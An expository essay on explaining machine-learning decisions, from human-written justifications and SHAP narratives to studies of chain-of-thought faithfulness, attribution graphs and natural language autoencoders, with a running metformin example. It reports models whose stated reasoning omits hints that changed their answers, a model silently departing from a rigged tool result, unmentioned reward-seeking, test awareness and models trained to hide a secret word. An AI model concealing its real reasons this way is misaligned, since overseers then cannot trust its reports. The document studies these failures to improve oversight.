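Later researchers trained models on explanations that people had written. Park, Hendricks and colleagues, in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), collected about 42,000 explanations of answers to questions about pictures and 54,000 explanations of what somebody in a picture was doing. For the activities, people received the correct label and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...". The resulting model chooses an answer, then writes a justification and marks the relevant part of the picture.

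When the model answered correctly, human judges rated its justification at least as good as the human-written one 45% of the time for questions and 38% for activities. When its answer was wrong, the justification could repeat the error. For example, it labelled a man painting the inside of a house as "vacuuming" and wrote that he was pushing a vacuum cleaner.

Park and colleagues also showed people the correct answer, but not the model's, and asked them to guess whether the model had answered correctly. Explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70% for questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone learned how the model worked. If the correct answer is "painting" and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, it's easy to guess that the model got it wrong.

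The model computes one attention map when it answers and another when it explains. For activities, the explaining map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the regions that people had marked as evidence, compared with 0.01 for the answering map. The map that better matched people's markings was therefore not the one involved in choosing the answer, although attention maps are an imperfect guide to what a network used.

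Similar work on text produced e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 human-written explanations, each of how two sentences are related (Camburu, 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*). For example, "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park" because a woman is a person and walking in the park implies being there.

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a language model on this and other datasets. If the word "explain" came before a film review, the model would write something like "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". It wrote the label first, so the words of the explanation could not have influenced the label. (In a chain of thought, a language model writes its reasoning before the answer, so there the text could have an influence.)

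On e-SNLI, the explanations scored 33.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, against 27.6 for the best earlier system. Raters judged that 90% of them supported the label, compared with 78% of the dataset's own explanations. Narang and colleagues thought the model had picked up quirks of the dataset that raised its scores, and doubted that it had become better than people at explaining. When they trained it on all the labels but only 100 of the explanations, its BLEU score was still higher than the earlier system's. A hundred examples were apparently enough to teach the form of an explanation, and none of them contained information about the model.

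Agreement with human text isn't always a good measure of justification either. In another dataset, one question was about what you fill with ink to print, and the human-written explanation for the answer "printer" was "health complications".

Narang and colleagues admit that their model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. Camburu offers a partial check by looking for contradictions. If a model explains one answer by saying there is a dog in the image and another by saying there is no dog in the same image, either the explanations are unfaithful or the model's process is flawed. Passing this check proves little, however. The hospital's separate program would never contradict itself, because it prints the same sentence about kidneys whatever the model's weights are.

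### Two models with the same justification

All the quality scores above compare a sentence with human-written sentences, with the image or text, or with the answer. None of them uses information about how the network reached the answer, so the same sentence would get the same score if a different network gave the same answer for a different reason.

Suppose the invented patient attends the hospital's kidney clinic, and another developer offers a metformin model with just one feature:

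$$z = -2 + 4(\text{patient attends the kidney clinic})$$

The patient gets z = 2 and a probability of 0.88, as in the original model. A doctor sees the same flag with the same number beside it, and reads "Poor kidney function makes the drug unsafe". The sentence is true of this patient and justifies the flags from both models equally well.

Now the patient moves to another clinic, with no change in the kidneys. The original model has no feature for clinics, so it still gives 0.88. The clinic model gives

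$$z = -2 + 0 = -2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

and the flag disappears, although the drug is as dangerous as before. The opposite mistake is also possible. A younger patient who doesn't drink heavily and attends the kidney clinic for kidney stones, with normal filtration, gets 0.12 from the original model and 0.88 from the clinic model.

The hospital might not notice the difference between the models for a long time. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 patients have slow filtration and 90 of those attend the kidney clinic, as do 10 patients with normal filtration. Each model flags 100 patients, and they agree on 980 of the 1,000. If someone checked the justification against laboratory results, it would be true for all 100 of the original model's flags and for 90 of the clinic model's. The other 10 would look like ordinary errors, and the 90 true justifications would not show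 that those flags were also based on clinic attendance.

The justification still helps the doctor deciding about this patient today. The doctor can look up the filtration rate and stop the drug for a good reason, whichever model raised the flag. But the justification doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do after a move, or after the hospital changes which patients it sends to the clinic.

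### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Hendricks and colleagues treat introspection and justification as two kinds of system. Sheh and Monteath see a continuum between them, with explanations that draw on a network's internal values partway along it. They cite the bird system as an example of learning explanations as part of the network. Such an explanation may use the same intermediate representations as the decision, but Sheh and Monteath accept that it did not necessarily come from the same operation.

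Even when the generator shares the classifier's representations, it can cite features that the classifier didn't use to reach its answer. Suppose most of the training pictures of grebes show water, and the classifier uses the water to recognise them. The same 8,192 numbers could also contain information about the red eye. Because people who describe birds write about eyes, the relevance loss would train the generator to pick out the eye and ignore the water.

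A better generator would receive each feature's contribution and be required to name the largest. For the original metformin model, it could write "The model flagged metformin because filtration is below 30, and the drug's label rules it out at that level". This combines a process description with a justification, and both are true. For the clinic model, it would have to write "The model flagged metformin because the patient attends the kidney clinic", which is an accurate process description but a poor reason to stop a drug.

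Process descriptions and justifications are different kinds of claim, because we check the first against the model and the second against the patient and the drug. A sentence can do well on both checks or on only one, so the two types aren't opposite ends of one scale. Sheh and Monteath are right, though, that the methods producing these claims differ by degree in how much they draw on the model's process.

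Park and colleagues argue that justification is a problem worth solving for its own sake. They want AI to decide whether a picture shows a calico cat and also to answer "why would one say this is an image of a calico cat". The word "one" is apt because the question asks for reasons anybody could have, whether or not the network had them.

### Turning attributions into stories

More recent systems give a language model some information about the classifier's behaviour and ask it to write the explanation. Cedro and Martens (2026) study such explanations in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*. They trained a classifier on each of six datasets and calculated SHAP values for 30 cases per dataset. Most of the methods they compared then passed these values to GPT-4.1, which wrote up to five sentences about each case.

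They distinguish descriptions, which list the important features, from narratives, which connect the features in a story about why the prediction occurred. They want narratives to have a continuous structure, cause and effect, fluent language and a varied vocabulary, and they propose seven metrics for these properties. One of these, the Continuous Structure Rate, uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

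$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Shuffling the sentences should make a story much less predictable but hardly affect a list. In one example, shuffling raised a narrative's perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative increase (CSR) of 0.52. A description of the same case had a CSR of 0.40. Across the six datasets, the seven metrics separated lists written from templates from narratives more consistently than older text measures did.

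All seven metrics use only the text, so they can't detect a false story. Cedro and Martens print several explanations of one loan decision, all based on the same attributions. The model predicted that the 22-year-old applicant was a good credit risk. One narrative says that the applicant's age reduced the risk and another says that it increased the risk, so they can't both be right about the attributions. A third, generated by the XAIstories method, also treats youth as a possible concern and suggests that the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability". Elsewhere, Cedro and Martens interpret almost identical attributions in the opposite way, with the loan counting against the applicant and age in favour. Yet XAIstories was one of the two methods with the best average ranks.

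The metric for cause and effect has a similar weakness, because it counts phrases like "as a result" and "therefore". Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately meaningless text to show that such a text can score well on the older measures. It has more of these phrases for its length than their sample narrative does, so it would score well on this part of their metric too.

Requiring a justification to state causes can also lead a language model to invent them. The SHAP values for the metformin flag don't explain why filtration matters. A language model that has to explain this will probably write that the drug builds up when the kidneys filter slowly. This is correct pharmacology, but "the drug would build up, so the model flagged it" misdescribes how the flag was produced, because the flagging model never used that fact.

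Some of these errors are easy to catch. Cedro and Martens mention an earlier framework that checks whether a narrative gives the features the same order, signs and values as the attributions. This check would settle the dispute about age. But a narrative that passes is only as faithful as the attributions, and SHAP gives the same attributions for a formula and a lookup table with the same outputs.

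### Should machines meet a human standard?

Like machine learning models, people often can't describe their own mental processes, but we still ask them for reasons. Narang and colleagues use this comparison to defend training models to explain themselves in words. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, develops it into a full argument, using the example of a council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain the ban with scans of its members' brains in the lead-up to the vote, but stating the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority is far more useful. Zerilli argues that if such reasons are good enough for people, they should normally be good enough for machines that do the same jobs.

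He accepts a readable reason as an explanation only if it is short and lets someone predict the system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. He requires successful prediction because we need to know that the cited factors really influenced the outputs, and such success is evidence that they did.

For the clinic model, the explanation "It flags patients with poor kidneys" correctly predicts 980 of 1,000 outputs, much better than most human reasons would do, but it fails when a patient changes clinics. Whether it passes Zerilli's test therefore depends on which cases we try. Zerilli discusses a similar problem with a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. He says an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores.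 That seems fair if the aim is to learn whom the scores affect. But if the aim is to show that a factor influenced the outputs, the test should include cases where that factor and its stand-in do not occur together, such as a patient who changes clinics.

Zerilli's best example also depends on the explanation being faithful. Researchers used LIME to show that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone can reject that reason, since snow is not a property of wolves. But a generator trained on human descriptions would probably have mentioned fur and ears, which would have hidden the error. His argument supports giving brief accounts of what a system relied on, but it gives little support to sentences written to suit the system's answer.

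The comparison with people is also limited because the council's members give reasons for their own votes, whereas Park and colleagues describe their model's output as a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person's explanation of somebody else's actions. We don't usually accept a bystander's account as the council's reasons, even if it makes a better case for the ban.

People can hide their reasons. Zerilli gives the example of a parole officer with a secret connection to a prisoner, and argues that supervised classifiers (those trained on labelled examples) are too simple to have ulterior motives. That may be true, but the clinic model has no motives and its justification can still mislead people about how it works, because different processes produce the flag and the justification.

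Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as more likely to recover, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Anyone judging its advice needs to know about that treatment as well as how the system used asthma. He also suggests that the simpler a system is, the fuller an explanation we should expect. By that rule, the hospital should expect more than the sentence about kidneys from either metformin model, because each formula fits on one line and shows whether the flag depends on the patient's kidneys or on the clinic.

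## Do language models' stated reasons match how they answer?

A large language model can't be described by a one-line formula, but it can write about its own answers. Suppose the hospital asks a language model whether metformin is safe for the invented patient, and it writes, "The filtration rate is 25. The label rules out metformin below 30. So the drug is unsafe." This is a good justification because a doctor can check it against the record and the label. With each step leading to the next, it also looks like a trace of how the model reached its answer, but nobody has shown that the model took those steps.

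A language model's stated reasons are called a chain of thought if it writes them before its answer, and a self-explanation if it writes them afterwards, when someone asks why. Some papers, including *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), use "self-explanation" for both. The order matters because a language model takes everything written so far as input when it writes the next token, so the reasons can influence the answer only if they come first.

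### When the text is part of the calculation

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it writes the next token. A chain of thought gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and then read it back. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, compares the written steps to an external memory. It describes parts of the attention mechanism, called heads, that specialise in retrieving the latest result. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5". Some of the model's steps therefore happen in the text itself, whereas MYCIN's explanations described steps the program had already taken.

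A model's written chain of thought doesn't always contribute to its answer. Pan and colleagues report that chains of thought greatly improve accuracy in mathematics and symbolic logic, but often make little difference on questions that depend on knowledge, and sometimes lower accuracy. Models can also work through several steps inside their layers without writing anything, or skip the steps by using a learned association between the question and the answer. A reader can't tell from the text which of these happened.

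Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish causal from explanatory faithfulness. A chain is causally faithful if the answer depends on its text, and explanatorily faithful if the text reflects how the model decided. If the hospital's model had compared 25 with 30 inside its layers before writing anything, deleting the chain wouldn't change the answer, but the chain would still accurately describe how the model decided.

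### Hints that change the answer

One way to detect an inaccurate chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The chains never mentioned the position of the answers and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong option.

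Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models by including an answer in the prompt as a hint, such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues' summary, that the models almost never admit the hint's influence, is too strong for these figures.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test on three smaller models. After the model answered normally, they chose one of the other options at random and added a sentence suggesting it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They kept only the cases where the model switched to that option, and had another language model judge whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. They also tried hints in the prompt's metadata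 and black squares that marked the suggested option. In every setting, the chain of thought left out the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels only 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Suppose someone adds a note to the patient's record that reads "The consultant thinks metformin is fine", and the model switches its answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Its chain of thought now reads "Filtration is 25, but the dose is low and the patient has taken the drug for years." A doctor can dispute these reasons, but can't tell from them that the model would have answered "unsafe" without the note.

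### Cutting the chain short

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued the chain from there.

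The table shows four of the tasks. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain or added a mistake at different points, and the two dependence scores are roughly the average share of answers that changed across those points.

| Task | Dependence, chain cut | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
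| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the model relied heavily on what it had written. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. On the easy science questions, the model mostly gave the same answer however the chain was altered.

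A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought even when the chain barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain improved accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, to test whether the model was using the extra tokens for calculations it didn't write down. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the gains from the chain of thought didn't come from the extra tokens alone. Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that its exact wording carried hidden information.

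On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their chains of thought, probably because they could answer more of the questions without them. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in this study, so they may not depend on their chains of thought for many questions that a 2023 model had to work out in writing. But they also get much harder questions, which they may still need to work out in writing.

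If a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought, that doesn't prove the chain false, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison of 25 with 30 is an example. Their tests address whether the chain affects the answer, but leave open much of the question of whether it explains the answer.

Sometimes the text of a chain of thought is enough to show that it leaves out part of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the longest side as 16, but when it adds up the sides it uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give 33 instead of 30, so the model must have got the 13 in a way it didn't write down.

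### How Claude added 36 and 59

To find out how a model actually reached its answer, researchers have to look inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study that used attribution graphs to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku on several tasks, including adding 36 and 59.

The graphs showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum. According to TechSpot, it combined approximate quantities such as "40ish and 60ish" and arrived at "92ish". The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

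When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. This is a good justification, because anyone can follow it and confirm that 95 is right. But it is a false process description, because the graphs show that the model estimated the sum and computed its last digit instead of carrying the 1.

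Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own way of adding numbers without writing out the steps. Training on human text doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the method. The hospital's separate justification program had the same problem, except that here one network both gives the answer and writes the justification.

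In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and apparently add them by manipulating the helix. A point's height could record a number's rough size, while its angle could record something that repeats, such as the last digit. This would loosely resemble Claude's two paths.

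Barez and colleagues include the addition study in their evidence against chains of thought, but the model described how it added only after it had answered. If it had written out the digits first, the carried 1 would have been in its input and might have affected the result. The study is therefore much better evidence about self-explanations than about chains of thought.

Anthropic's researchers also examined some chains of thought. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the chain was faithful, because features for the square root of 64 were active inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model had calculated it according to the chain, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In another case, they added a hint that the answer was 4, and the model worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8, which would lead to 4.

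The evidence that the model worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it didn't calculate the cosine, because the researchers found that the hint influenced an earlier step. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so the model could have calculated the cosine without the graph showing it. The same model wrote both faithful and unfaithful chains, so one test isn't enough to decide whether to trust its chains in general. Such checks are also slow, since it took a few hours of human work to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

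### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model without further checks. They require four things of a faithful chain:

- **Causal relevance:** its steps matter, so replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the stated reasoning, and not from something else such as a hint.
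- **Completeness:** it includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't belong on the list, because an explanation can accurately describe a bad process. Barez and colleagues seem to notice this when they write that soundness isn't strictly required, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

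They also tried to measure how often researchers rely on chains of thought. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention the technique, and used GPT-4o to sort extracts from each paper by how much its argument depended on chains of thought. In 217 papers (21.7%), the central claims depended on the chain reflecting the model's actual computation. Of these, 186 used chains in their method, for instance to diagnose errors, and 31 relied on them for safety or deployment. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers), though the sample is small. If the chains were unfaithful, these papers' conclusions would lose support, but they could still be correct.

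Zaman and Srivastava object to the evidence from hints. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any readable account of it must leave things out. They therefore argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They also applied three other tests to chains that had failed the hint test.

Researchers tested in two ways whether a model's answers depend on its written chain of reasoning. First, they replaced each chain with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so those answers had depended on the chain. Second, they retrained the model to forget individual reasoning steps, then checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no chain. For one model, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This is a lenient standard,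 because one such step is enough for the whole chain to count as faithful.

Third, they generated many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n chains switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint and 16 chains, one model reached nearly 0.9, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava think that extra samples wouldn't help if the chains were really unfaithful, so they take the rise as a sign of incompleteness.

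However, the score will rise for any model that mentions the hint occasionally. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A doctor usually sees one chain, so the 13% matters more than the 0.89. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints, so there is even less reason to think the models would disclose those hints given more chances.

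Their best argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one thing's effect passes through another. They found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. In the hospital example, the consultant's note might lead the model to write "the dose is low", and that sentence might then lead it to answer "safe". The chain of thought would be a cause of the answer, rather than something made up to fit an answer the model had already reached.

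Even so, whether the chain explains the answer depends on the contrast the doctor has in mind. If the doctor asks why the model answered "safe" after considering the dose, the chain may be a good explanation. If the doctor asks why it answered "safe" when it would otherwise have answered "unsafe", the explanation is the note, which the chain leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava would call this chain incomplete and Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, but either way the doctor won't know that the answer depends on the note.

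The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they want researchers to use several tests together. Barez and colleagues still recommend chains of thought for communicating with people and monitoring models. Zaman and Srivastava show that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain false, but they don't show that the omission is harmless.

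### Can models learn to report what mattered?

Researchers can check some self-explanations directly against a model's behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible to change its own classification, and finally classified the edited text. Kalyvas and colleagues measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the classification.

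Larger models did much better. Across models ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. This is consistent with the finding of Lanham and colleagues that larger models depend less on their chains of thought, because a model can be good at predicting which edit will change its answer without needing to write out its reasoning.

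A model could also pass this test without self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review would flip the classification of almost any competent model, just as changing the filtration rate from 25 to 80 would satisfy almost any metformin checker. Larger models may simply be better at identifying which words matter to the task. A harder test would be whether a model predicts its own flips better than another model of equal ability does.

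Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing the text. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. It also made them less faithful, because the edits flipped the classification less often.

Cheah and colleagues tried to train for faithfulness itself. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, a question might say that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and ask why. If they insert "secretly", the model might switch its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation shouldn't mention it. The model gets a reward of

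$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This prevents an easy trick. If the reward depended only on mentioning influential words, a model could earn it by mentioning every word.

The training raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a task that Cheah and colleagues had kept out of training. The trained models still make many mistakes. For example, if the insertion changed the answer in half of all cases, a model that mentioned it in 80% of the cases where it mattered and 20% of the cases where it didn't would score 0.6.

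Cheah and colleagues first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but they still failed to mention the same insertions when explaining their answers.

The reward also covers only influences that the researchers insert. Training on random words mostly didn't teach the models to report a user's stated opinion, or vice versa, although one of the two models showed some transfer from words to opinions. The hospital therefore couldn't assume that a model trained this way would mention the consultant's note, let alone a bias nobody had thought to test for.

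Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests work well for language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, as when it assigns a sentiment to a review after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one. Some apparent failures of faithfulness may therefore be caused by the test.

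They propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make better decisions. For example, a model might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They would still judge explanations by faithfulness, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

That goes too far. As with the two metformin models, a doctor who confirms the low filtration rate in the record has a good reason to stop the drug, however the model reached its answer. But someone who has to predict or repair the model needs its stated reasons to be faithful.

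### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains a program to translate a model's activations into English, rather than relying on the model's own account. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code, then rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is text.

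The program has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token, from one layer, and writes a short description. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. If h stands for the original activations, ĥ for the rebuilt ones and h̄ for the average, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

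A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both parts on summaries of the text leading up to each token, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4 and a readable style. They then train the two parts together to improve the reconstruction, which raises the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can point to what a model leaves out of its stated reasons. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure, and an attribution graph supported this. In another test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, but chose not to. Its written reasoning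 never mentioned that this might be a test, but the descriptions referred to a constructed scenario.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the score doesn't test whether a description is true. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, but the text can still be wrong about what they represent or do. Suppose nearly all patients with slow filtration in the training texts were on dialysis. The verbalizer could write "this patient is on dialysis" whenever the model represents slow filtration, and the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the right activations from that sentence. The score would then be high even for a patient who has never had dialysis.

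Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support this objection. The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved. Broad themes are more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, a description correctly identified the topic but named a source the text didn't mention. Claims that recur across several tokens are also more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such record of what the model represents about its own situation.

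Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations at one token, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made it give odd numbers more often than a random change did, which shows that the change affected the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this but notes that the activations might represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief about rewards.

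The evidence on whether a model represents its situation as a test has the same problem. The descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make an evaluation more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only how artificial a prompt looks.

Later work suggests that the method is useful for finding things that models don't report. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers models that developers had trained to conceal a secret word. Describing how a trained model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. The descriptions were less complete when researchers built activations by adding and subtracting words, as in an analogy. They usually named the resulting word but rarely the subtracted one, so they didn't show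 how the result had come about.

The secret-word models had learned to hide something, but ordinary models also fail to report information that their activations contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, with the questions phrased in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

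So a model's failure to report something is only weak evidence that its activations don't contain it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the information it has about a writer. The simplest way to find out whether the consultant's note changed the hospital model's answer is still to delete the note and ask again.

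## What is an explanation from scientific principles?

Deleting the consultant's note can show whether the note changed the hospital model's answer, but not whether metformin is safe for the patient. The drug's safety depends on how the body handles it. An explanation could start from the fact that the kidneys clear metformin from the blood, but philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what turns true statements like this into an explanation.

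### Deriving a drug level from a law

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the most influential answer, the deductive-nomological (DN) model ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"). In this model, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the explanandum, the thing to be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists their conditions: the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow.

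Not every true generalisation is a law. In Hempel's example, it might be true that everyone on the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, but this wouldn't explain why a particular member was bald. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does help to explain why a particular gas expanded. With a law among its premises, the argument shows that the event was to be expected, and for Hempel this is what it means to understand the event.

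The metformin case fits this form quite well. Pharmacologists describe how fast the body removes a drug by its clearance, the volume of blood that the body rids of the drug each minute. Multiplying the clearance CL by the concentration C gives the amount that leaves each minute. If the drug keeps entering the blood at a rate R, the concentration rises until as much leaves as enters:

$$R = CL \times C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \frac{R}{CL}$$

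Suppose 0.5 mg of metformin enters the blood each minute. A person with a clearance of 500 ml a minute settles at 0.001 mg per ml, or 1 mg per litre. The invented patient's filtration rate is 25, a quarter of a healthy 100. If clearance falls in proportion, it is 125 ml a minute, and the concentration settles at 4 mg per litre. As a DN argument:

- **Law:** the steady concentration of a drug is its rate of entry divided by its clearance.
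- **Law:** metformin's clearance is proportional to the kidneys' filtration rate.
- **Condition:** the patient takes the same dose as a person with healthy kidneys.
- **Condition:** the patient's filtration rate is a quarter of that person's.
- **Conclusion:** the patient's concentration is four times that person's.

The second law is only approximate, because the kidneys pump metformin into the urine as well as filtering it. Biology has many generalisations like this. Even Mendel's law of segregation, according to which each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an even chance of being passed on, has exceptions. Philosophers disagree about whether such generalisations count as laws. If they don't, the DN model excludes many explanations in medicine.

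The conclusion is about a concentration, so explaining the danger requires another premise. Metformin can increase the risk of lactic acidosis in some patients with poor kidney function, according to the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016). The FDA also set the label's limit of 30 and advises against starting the drug when the filtration rate is between 30 and 45.

The limit of 30 does not follow from the equation. The concentration is 3.2 times the healthy level at a filtration rate of 31 and 3.4 times at 29, with no sudden jump in between. The equation also implies that a quarter of the dose would bring the patient back to 1 mg per litre, yet the label rules the drug out at any dose. The limit is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and the derivation gives only part of the reason for it.

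### Does the derivation explain the flag?

None of the premises is about the classifier, so the flag doesn't follow from them. To derive the flag, we need the score formula, the cut-off and the patient's recorded features, but none of the pharmacology. We can also derive the high concentration without the formula.

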